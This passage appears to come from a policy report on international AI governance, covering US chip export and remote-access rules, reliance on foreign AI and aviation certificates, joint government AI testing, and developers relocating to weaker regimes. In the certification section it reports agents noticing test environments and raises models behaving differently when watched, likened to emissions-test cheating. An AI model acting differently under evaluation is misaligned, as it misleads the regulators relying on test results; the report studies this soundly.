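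The Bureau of Industry and Security answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. Under its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needed a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to an independent Malaysian company. Genuine data-centre operators that already had chips could keep using them for the time being.

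Meanwhile, the administration had made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. In January 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let the bureau consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case if the applicant met certain conditions. Previously, the bureau had presumed that it would refuse them. China, which was at the bottom of the scale, had gained access without any change in how it supervised AI.

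### Renting chips in another country

The 2026 guidance applied to buying chips, but a Chinese company could also rent them. The bureau had said in a 2009 opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, because the chips stayed where they were. American export controls therefore didn't stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting chips to a company that could not buy them, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

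Chinese companies used this opening on a large scale. CSIS reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Based on the earlier figures, that is nine times the power needed to run all the H100s allowed under Malaysia's cap, although ByteDance would use some of the capacity for ordinary computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, partly closed the opening. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or another bottom-tier country. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The bureau will decide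 each application on its merits.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip used earlier for the IAIO's thresholds, 760 chips would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek V3's training, just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to run experiments and train modest models, but not to train a leading one.

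It could also try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres, but the rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share their work. A large training run needs such links because the chips constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions doesn't need them, so Chinese companies may find it easier to keep running finished models abroad than to train new ones there.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see online. The exemption covers much of ByteDance's business, but it also makes the rule harder to enforce. The same chips can be used to recommend videos or train a chatbot, and a data centre's operator may not be able to tell which a customer is doing.

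How far the rule slows Chinese developers will also depend on how many licences the bureau grants.

### Five countries under suspicion

The November rule also brought back a kind of country list. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which the bureau says present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The bureau warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

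American companies don't need this licence if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian or German company can. The chip exception covers only companies with an American headquarters or parent company, whereas aviation's exception for aircraft hired with their crews covers carriers from any country with good oversight.

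Days before the rule came out, the press reported on links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. At the price CSIS gives, about $25,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 300,000 H100s, six times the Diffusion Rule's per-country cap.

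The governments responded quickly. The day after the announcement, Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China and would look more closely at the companies involved, especially data centres. Singapore said it did not condone firms using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws. Indonesia began asking its industry how the rule would affect investment.

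It is too early to tell whether these statements will lead to better enforcement, and some enforcement work had begun before the listing. Malaysia said on 13 November that it was checking whether imported chips had since left the country. Indonesian officials had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary's office in an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks without chips. Fear of American restrictions may have encouraged this work, much as airlines and regulators sometimes act before the EU imposes a ban.

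### How four countries' positions changed

The table shows the position of a local company that wants to buy thousands of advanced chips for its own use.

| Country | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | After May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No cap | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Poland | Country cap | No licence needed | No licence needed |
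| Malaysia | Country cap | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| China | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal, then case-by-case review for some chips from January 2026 | New limit on renting chips abroad as well |

None of these changes depended on how well the country regulated AI. Poland became free to buy chips because a new administration disliked the old rule, and Malaysia lost that freedom because American officials had become more worried about smuggling. A data centre takes years to plan, build and pay for, so a company in Malaysia could have seen the conditions change twice before it finished one.

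### A strong gate, but little reward for reform

The chip rules avoid the main weakness of a ban on foreign models. Unlike a model's weights, a chip can be in only one place, so a smuggler has to move hundreds of thousands of them to supply a large developer. The American government can also control chips that companies make abroad with American technology, and the November rule kept this power when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule. A country that loses access can't easily replace the chips. In early 2025, CSIS judged that Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and that the company made too few to supply much of the world.

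The control weakens once a chip leaves the factory. Officials then depend on local customs officers, on data centres to check who really owns their customers, and on customers to describe their work honestly. Megaspeed's alleged shipments suggest how much could get through. Chips that Chinese companies already have will also keep working.

The rules are much worse at getting a country to improve its oversight, because they give it no such standard to meet. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier government could double its cap, but CSIS saw no way for it to reach the top tier. The think tank proposed clear "graduation requirements", with a new intermediate tier for countries that invested heavily in data centres and enforced export controls better. That would have given governments a goal, but the goal would still have been about stopping smuggling.

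Singapore can now inspect more shipments and prosecute more smugglers, which would serve the American aim. But it can't reduce Chinese demand for chips or change its location, and both affect the risk that chips will be diverted through Singapore. It would gain nothing by hiring better AI inspectors or requiring companies to test dangerous models.

A government could also use export controls for safety by allowing large chip sales only to countries that require such tests. Trager and colleagues proposed something similar by including export bans in the IAIO plan. This would be difficult because the few governments that control chip exports, above all the American one, would have to approve sales to rivals that met the standard and refuse allies that didn't. The January 2025 rule did not do this even among allies, since it ranked countries partly by their support for American foreign policy.

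The American government also dropped its control on closed model weights when it formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the legal category the Bureau of Industry and Security had created for them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which concentrates on chips and who may use them. A country's tier therefore no longer decides whether an American company may keep a powerful closed model's weights there, and neither does the quality of its AI regulator.

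## Can one country rely on another's ratings and tests?

Few governments can examine an advanced AI model themselves. The others can admit foreign models unchecked or rely on another regulator's rating, certificate or test. Aviation regulators routinely rely on each other's work, though two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed the risk. AI regulators have much less to rely on. Government testers have got different results from the same model, and no organisation inspects national AI regulators the way ICAO inspects aviation authorities.

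### What aviation regulators borrow

A country that relies on another's approval saves time and money and needs fewer specialists. A large authority takes years to approve a new airliner and needs experts in engines, structures and software. A country with a dozen airliners can't employ such a team, and its airlines would have to wait for new aircraft if it tried to do the work itself.

Some countries act on safety audits they didn't conduct. In March 2015, after ICAO's auditors reported a significant safety concern about Thailand, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The EU had the same finding but banned no Thai airlines, so regulators can reach different decisions from the same audit.

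Companies also rely on safety judgements made by others. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has run a common safety audit since 2003, and an airline can read a partner's audit report instead of sending its own inspectors. The American ratings determine whether a foreign airline can start a codeshare with an American one, and insurers have reacted to both the American and the European lists.

Countries rely on each other most when approving aircraft designs. The aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country approves each new design by issuing a "type certificate". Other large authorities then "validate" the certificate, usually under an agreement with that country. They examine selected features, such as new technology, and accept the first authority's findings on the rest. Many smaller countries accept the certificate with little or no review.

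### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically using data from a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A regulator in Africa or Asia that accepted the American certificate was partly accepting Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and a later review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had not fully understood the function.

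China grounded the aircraft first, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted anyway, and the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it. Canada and then the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, so its motives may have been mixed. But the regulators that stopped waiting for the FAA turned out to be right.

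Other regulators stopped following the FAA so closely after the 737 MAX was grounded. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020. EASA made its own test flights and waited until January 2021, and China did not approve the changes until December 2021. EASA also said it would examine more of each new American design itself. Small authorities could not repeat that work, so they still had to choose whose judgement to follow.

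An invented example shows what reliance costs. Suppose each regulator has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If three regulators check independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

If three regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault and they check independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. If two of them copy the first, it stays at 10 per cent, yet a certificate with three signatures can easily be mistaken for proof of three checks. Real checks are never fully independent, because regulators read the same documents and learn the same methods, so a second check helps less than the calculation for independent checks implies.

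### Do government testers agree about AI?

The best evidence comes from a network of government AI institutes founded in November 2024. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States are members, but China is not.

In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores out of 100:

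| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams' mathematics scores for the model differed by 6.5 points. After sharing their code and the model's answers, the teams found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Correcting these differences cut the gap to 1.6 points.

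The gap in reading comprehension had another cause. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans gave it basic ones. None of them made a mistake, but they measured slightly different things, since only the Americans tested how well the model does with help.

That choice can decide whether a regulator approves a model. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 80, the American institute would have rejected a model that the other two approved. The American method would also have measured the danger better, because a determined criminal would improve the instructions too.

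A second exercise tested models' safeguards in languages including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The third was harder because it tested agents. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise.

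In the part on fraud and leaks, two AI judges and people from the institutes graded the same behaviour. One judge disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human graders could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the real rate of disagreement could be higher. Partly because of these disagreements, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a follow-up test on leaks of sensitive data.

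In the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU institutes agreed on a common starting set-up and then varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. The choice of test mattered far more. One model solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in one public collection but only about a tenth in another. On the easier collection, each of the two models solved roughly half of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so an institute that tried each puzzle only once could get a different result if it repeated the test.

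A joint test also provides less independent checking than its list of participants suggests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but neither Kenya nor Canada has any documented model runs. The record may be incomplete, and both countries may have preferred other work. Still, a government that cites such a test as the finding of nine institutes may be relying on model runs by only one or two of them.

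The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a Kenyan regulator that relied on their verdicts in Kiswahili would be using the method in one of its three weakest languages.

### Shared methods, but no shared verdicts

In December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the science of measurement its focus. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, says the American member will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

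The first shared guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice* (2026), addresses some of the problems that the joint tests exposed. It tells testers to score every model's answers the same way, record each change they make to their instructions, and compare automatic grading with human grading on a sample.

But the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their abilities. It leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A regulator would most need guidance on these to accept another country's finding that a model is safe. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). None of this obliges a member to accept another's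 results.

### Testing bodies outside the EU

The EU AI Act allows one kind of reliance on foreign testing bodies. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an independent testing body, which EU law calls a notified body. Under *Article 39* (European Commission, 2026), a body based outside the EU can do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent level of compliance. Under the Act's preamble (DATUREX, *Recital 127*), the Commission should seek such agreements, partly because of the EU's commitments under world trade rules.

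Suppose a Canadian company makes software that reads X-rays. With an agreement in place, a laboratory in Toronto could issue the certificate, so the company wouldn't have to pay for a second examination in Europe. But the laboratory would apply the EU's requirements, not Canada's. Article 39 lets the EU rely on foreign testers without relying on foreign rules or foreign regulators' opinions of a product.

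It also doesn't cover general-purpose models, which need no certificate from a notified body, so it would not help with the models that worry governments most. The EU is also still building its own system. When the European Union (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July, one reason it gave was that member states were late in setting up their arrangements for assessing products.

Such agreements can fail for reasons unrelated to testing. The EU and Switzerland had long accepted each other's certificates for medical devices. In May 2021, talks on a wider treaty collapsed, and the EU declined to update the agreement to cover its new device rules. Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the requirements for foreign firms, including appointing a representative in the EU, even though the safety of their products had not changed.

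### Adequacy decisions

The EU already certifies whole jurisdictions for data protection. Under the GDPR, the Commission examines a country's laws, regulators and courts, and can declare that the country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there without further safeguards, which benefits every company in that country. Japan, South Korea and New Zealand have such decisions. The foreign law need not copy the GDPR, but the EU's highest court requires protection that is "essentially equivalent".

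The court has struck down two of these decisions, both concerning the United States. The first, Safe Harbour, was adopted in 2000 and let companies certify themselves. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems challenged it after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In 2015 the court annulled the decision because it allowed American authorities broad access to Europeans' data and gave Europeans no legal remedy. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, was adopted in 2016. The court annulled it in 2020, finding that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not get an effective hearing. More than 5,000 companies were using Privacy Shield at the time.

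A third decision followed in 2023. A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The court judged the situation in 2023, but President Trump removed most members of an American oversight board in January 2025, and the arrangement depends partly on that board. A country's rating can thus become doubtful even if the companies that rely on it have not changed.

An AI version could bring a similar benefit. The EU could declare that South Korea, for example, supervises developers adequately, and then accept its regulator's checks on Korean models. The American cases suggest that courts need the power to review ratings, because the Commission twice approved the United States when it had strong commercial reasons to do so. They also suggest that ratings should expire unless renewed, as with the EU's 2021 recognition of British data protection, which was set to last four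 years.

Deciding what the Commission would examine is the harder problem. Data-protection law gives people rights that a lawyer can compare across countries. An adequate AI regulator would also have to be good at finding dangerous models, which the Commission couldn't judge just by reading the country's laws.

### Grading countries by public searches

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, shows how far such a rating can be based on public documents. It comes from the World Internet Conference, the China-based body that also produced the 2025 report on global AI governance. It graded 24 countries on 22 indicators, using a scale of S (the best), A, B, C and D. Researchers searched laws, official websites and company publications for 130 specific facts and recorded "yes" or "no" for each. A rule then turned the answers into grades.

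One indicator covers mutual recognition of certificates, disputes and cross-border enforcement. It depends on six facts:

1. The country's accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement.
2. The country has an agreement with another country on regulating AI.
3. It has a channel for cross-border complaints about AI.
4. It has taken part in a joint investigation or similar cooperation since 2024.
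5. Its courts or authorities have issued a decision about a foreign AI provider since 2024.
6. It has rules on compliance or market access for AI services from abroad.

A country with all six facts gets an S. An A requires facts 4 and 5, plus either 3 or 6. A B requires 4 or 5, and a C requires 3 or 6. Any other country gets a D. The table applies the rule to three invented countries.

| Country | Facts found | Grade |
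|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | D |
| Second | 5 only | B |
| Third | 3, 4 and 5 | A |

The first country gets the lowest grade, even though it has signed a recognition arrangement and cooperates with a foreign regulator. The second gets a B, even though it has done nothing more than fine a foreign chatbot company once. Facts 1 and 2 don't affect a country's grade unless all the other facts are also true of it. A government that used this indicator to find partners for mutual recognition could easily choose the wrong ones.

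Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries got an S or an A on this indicator. Only five got one of those grades for controlling how companies deploy AI, and six for reporting incidents. These figures are useful for seeing what governments have written down, and they are consistent with the shortage of binding rules that Schwab and colleagues found.

The ratings show much less about how well anybody does the work. Companies' own publications can satisfy two of the three conditions for an S in attacking models to find their faults, so the grade may reflect a country's developers more than its regulator. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, which favours countries that publish a lot. European experts learned in Suriname that inspectors closed safety findings without asking what had caused them, which no search would have revealed.

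To its credit, the report gives no country an overall grade and warns against reading it as a ranking. Its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions, and staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. Few governments would let a rival's institutions decide whose AI to admit, even if the grades are accurate. The report proposes starting with joint evaluations and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results.

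### A certificate for a moving target

The main objection to one country relying on another's AI certificates is that a certificate has to describe something that stays the same and rest on tests that people trust. An aircraft design meets both conditions fairly well. A manufacturer needs approval for any major change, and the large authorities agree on what counts as safe enough. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

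AI models meet neither condition. A provider can change a hosted model overnight, along with its safeguards and the tools it can use. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable chance of disaster, and in the joint tests careful institutes disagreed about much simpler things. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even an unchanged model may behave differently when it receives requests that nobody tried before certification.

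A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, agents seemed aware in at least seven English-language cases that their surroundings were simulated. One model created a fake identity as instructed, but described the task as an exercise and warned against doing such things for real. These cases are few, and badly designed tools explain some of them. But if a model behaves worse in tests because it thinks nothing is at stake, or better because it thinks someone is watching, the results will mislead every country that relies on them.

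In the EU, one member state's approval of a car design is valid in all the others. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. The fraud became public in the United States in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A second check helps most when it differs from the first. Repeating the official test in every EU country would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed each time.

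The contrast with aircraft is partly overstated, because MCAS also changed during development and the FAA failed to keep up. An AI certificate could name an exact version of a model and lapse when the provider makes a significant change. That would work for model weights, which don't change by themselves. It would be harder for a hosted service, which the provider may adjust every week, and regulators would have to decide which changes matter.

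Wasi and colleagues propose that countries share information about AI systems instead of judgments on them. Each system would carry a label that software can read, and each country would apply its own legal limits to the facts on the label. Countries would need a common standard for measuring and reporting those facts. However, the measures in the proposal are bias, energy use and the origin of training data, none of which shows whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

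Models change quickly, which is also a reason to rate regulators instead of models. A good regulator can test each new version as it appears, while a certificate for last month's version may already be useless. But a foreign government would have to know that the regulator was good. It could send its own experts to watch the regulator work, or give its experts and the regulator's the same model with a planted fault and see whether both teams found it. For now, though, there are few regulators to rate, because most government bodies that test models can't act on the results.

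Until more such regulators exist, it is safer for a country to rely on another's warnings than on its approvals. If one institute shows that a model can break into a bank's network, another can repeat the attack to check. But if the institute reports that the model failed, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have given it poor instructions. A country that acts on a false warning loses some use of a good product, while one that acts on a false approval can lose much more. In March 2019, the countries that acted on the evidence of two crashes did better than those that waited for the FAA to reverse its position.

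A small country could also ask a provider for the evidence behind an approval, including the exact model version tested, the instructions used and the full record of the model's answers. It could then repeat a small sample of the tests in its own language. The American, British and Singaporean institutes found out why their results on school mathematics differed by sharing this kind of material. Developers may refuse to hand over records that reveal trade secrets or explain how to build a weapon, and a country with a small market may not have the leverage to insist.

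## Do AI developers move to where rules are weak?

Hardly any AI developers are known to have moved their companies to escape AI rules. Chinese developers do train models in countries where they can get better chips, and several large American companies have held products back from the EU. People use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for four different things:

- moving the company itself;
- moving the training run while the company stays where it is;
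- serving customers in a strict jurisdiction from a lax one;
- keeping a product out of the strict jurisdiction altogether.

Keeping a product out is arbitrage only in a loose sense, because the developer gives up the market instead of getting round its rules.

### Moving the company

Companies threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might pull out of the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other executives warned in open letters that the Act could lead companies to relocate. But Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, is still based in Paris.

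A developer would gain little by leaving the EU, because the AI Act applies to whatever it offers there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. If a company spent €2 million developing hiring software, compliance would add at most €340,000. Moving from Paris to Dubai wouldn't save that money unless the company also gave up its EU customers.

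OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) responds that China, the main US rival, is not one of those places. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu delayed its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. But those rules mostly cover political content, so they may do little about dangerous capabilities.

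The clearest example so far of an AI developer relocating is Manus, a start-up founded in China that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. American investment rules and chip controls restrict Chinese AI companies more than Singaporean ones. Manus was therefore escaping restrictions on its home country, and there is no sign that it wanted weaker safety rules. Even after the move, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine Meta's agreement to buy the company.

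Counting relocations misses founders who avoid a strict country from the start, and nobody knows how many do. Developers could also choose between authorities inside the EU. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some will pick the member state with the easiest "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The paper doesn't measure whether this happens.

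### Training abroad: Getty Images v Stability AI

A British court case shows what a developer can gain by training abroad. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI for copying millions of its pictures to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers only copying in the UK, and Stability had trained the model on computers elsewhere. According to *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (McDonagh, 2026), it didn't help Getty that Stability was a British company with developers in the UK. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty admitted it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped this part of its case during the trial.

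Getty then relied on a rule about imports, arguing that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in the UK would have broken copyright law. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the High Court judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" under the law. She also accepted that downloading it can count as importing it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. But she rejected the claim because the weights had never contained copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about generated pictures that included its watermark.

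The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, copyright will work as a market-access condition for downloadable models. A developer could train anywhere, but couldn't distribute the weights in the UK if the same training would have been illegal there. It might still be able to offer UK users a hosted service while keeping the weights abroad.

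The case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad to avoid British law. Companies often rent computers abroad because the large clusters are there. But the ruling may encourage other developers to leave the UK out of their training to avoid its law. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, suggest developers may conclude that doing no training in the UK reduces their risk.

The EU AI Act is meant to keep developers from avoiding EU copyright rules by training their models elsewhere. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. Suppose a photographer in Lyon puts a notice on her website forbidding AI training, and a company copies her pictures in Texas. French copyright law may not cover that copying, so she may be unable to sue. The AI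 Office could still act against the company if the company offers the model in the EU without a policy of respecting such notices.

How far this duty extends is unsettled. Yew and colleagues point out that it refers to EU copyright law, which may not cover training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a company could argue that its policy need not apply to training in Texas.

Courts could avoid the question of where a model was trained by looking at what it produces. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable for such answers wherever it trained the model.

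### Training abroad: Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

Developers have a stronger reason to train abroad when they can't get good chips at home. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented there about 300 servers with Nvidia chips.

In July 2026 the American government accused Moonshot, a leading developer, of something similar. When Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model, he also said that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

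Kratsios's wording covers two acts with different legal consequences. If Moonshot obtained the servers through a subsidiary, the seller needed an American licence. If it only rented them from a Thai data centre, the rental was probably legal, because the American government did not count renting out computing power as an export.

Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot answered requests for comment. Nvidia had said earlier that it operated on the basis that no such loophole existed (方, *白宮指控月之暗面竊取美AI模型 疑經泰國繞道購輝達晶片*, 2026). China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). A few days later, its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*,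 2026).

Researchers mostly disputed the copying claim. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported the same objection from several researchers.

The claim about Thailand is easier to believe, because other Chinese companies were getting chips abroad in the same period. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a supply-chain source who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries in about a year. That is one anonymous estimate, and it isn't specific to Moonshot. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot was getting round American export controls, but nobody has suggested that it went to Thailand for weaker AI safety rules.

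### Serving a strict country from a lax one

DeepSeek served Europeans from China while claiming that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and Clearview, based in the United States, ignored European fines. Some smaller companies seem to choose their location to make enforcement harder. Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company in October 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, but a company like this has little to lose in Italy.

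A more respectable company could put a person between the model and its European customers, a general idea that Yew and colleagues describe. In a hypothetical case, a French insurer sends its claims to an office in Morocco, where a model recommends which ones to refuse and a clerk decides. Only the clerk's decision goes back to France, so the insurer could argue that nobody used the AI's output in the EU. But if the clerk nearly always follows the model, French customers are little safer than if the model had decided alone.

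This may not work, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. American courts have been sceptical of a similar argument. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because it had analysed people's faces on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because people in Illinois had taken and uploaded the photographs.

In mid-2025, Yew and colleagues found few documented cases of companies avoiding the AI Act in any way. Few of its duties applied then, so companies had little to avoid.

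### Keeping products out of the EU

There is much better evidence that large companies delay products in the EU.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
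| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition |

None of these delays was mainly due to the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open some iPhone features to rivals. Apple was campaigning against that law, so it had a reason to make it look bad. Some of the delay may have been ordinary commercial caution, since Apple added several European languages in the same update that brought Apple Intelligence to the EU.

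Google's launch of Bard suggests that enforcement can matter as much as the text of a law. The UK had kept almost the same privacy law as the EU, yet Google opened Bard to British users in March 2023 and postponed the EU launch after Ireland's regulator said it had not received enough information. By the time Bard launched in the EU, Google had given users more information and more control over their data, so the entry condition had worked from the regulator's point of view.

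In 2024 Meta released open-weight versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. But anyone in the EU could find a copy online, so the restriction mainly affected those who respected the licence.

### What ties a developer down

Data and weights hardly tie a developer to a place. A few engineers can carry a training set in their luggage, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights can cross a connection of 10 gigabits a second in

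(1.4 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes.

Chips and electricity are much harder to move. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, and the United States can attach conditions to the chips wherever they go. These constraints apply more to the training run than to the company, because engineers in Beijing can control a training run in Malaysia remotely. This is probably why developers move training more readily than headquarters. It also means developers go where there is power and money for data centres, whether or not the rules there are weak. OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi has ample power and money, but still needs American approval for its chips.

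Staff and capital make it hard for an AI company to move. Experienced researchers are concentrated in a few places, such as San Francisco, London and Beijing, and many wouldn't follow an employer to a country with weak rules. Investors may worry that a company in an obscure jurisdiction would be hard to sue or sell.

Entry conditions rely on a developer's need for customers in the market. A developer can put its office and servers almost anywhere, but it can't move customers such as Germany's hospitals and car makers. Entry conditions have little influence on a developer that gives its model away or earns its money elsewhere.

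Rules on data centres are the easiest for developers to avoid by moving computing work abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies check and report on their AI customers, warns that developers could send their work to a country with laxer rules. It recommends that governments harmonise their rules, but does not settle how to get enough of them to join.

### A race to the bottom?

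Shipping is the usual warning that companies will move to where rules are weak. Every ship must be registered in a country, and owners can choose almost any country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register almost half of the world's merchant tonnage, though few of the owners live there. Their registries attract owners by offering low taxes and freedom to hire cheap foreign crews. If safety rules also cost owners money, a registry can win business by relaxing them, and other registries may have to do the same.

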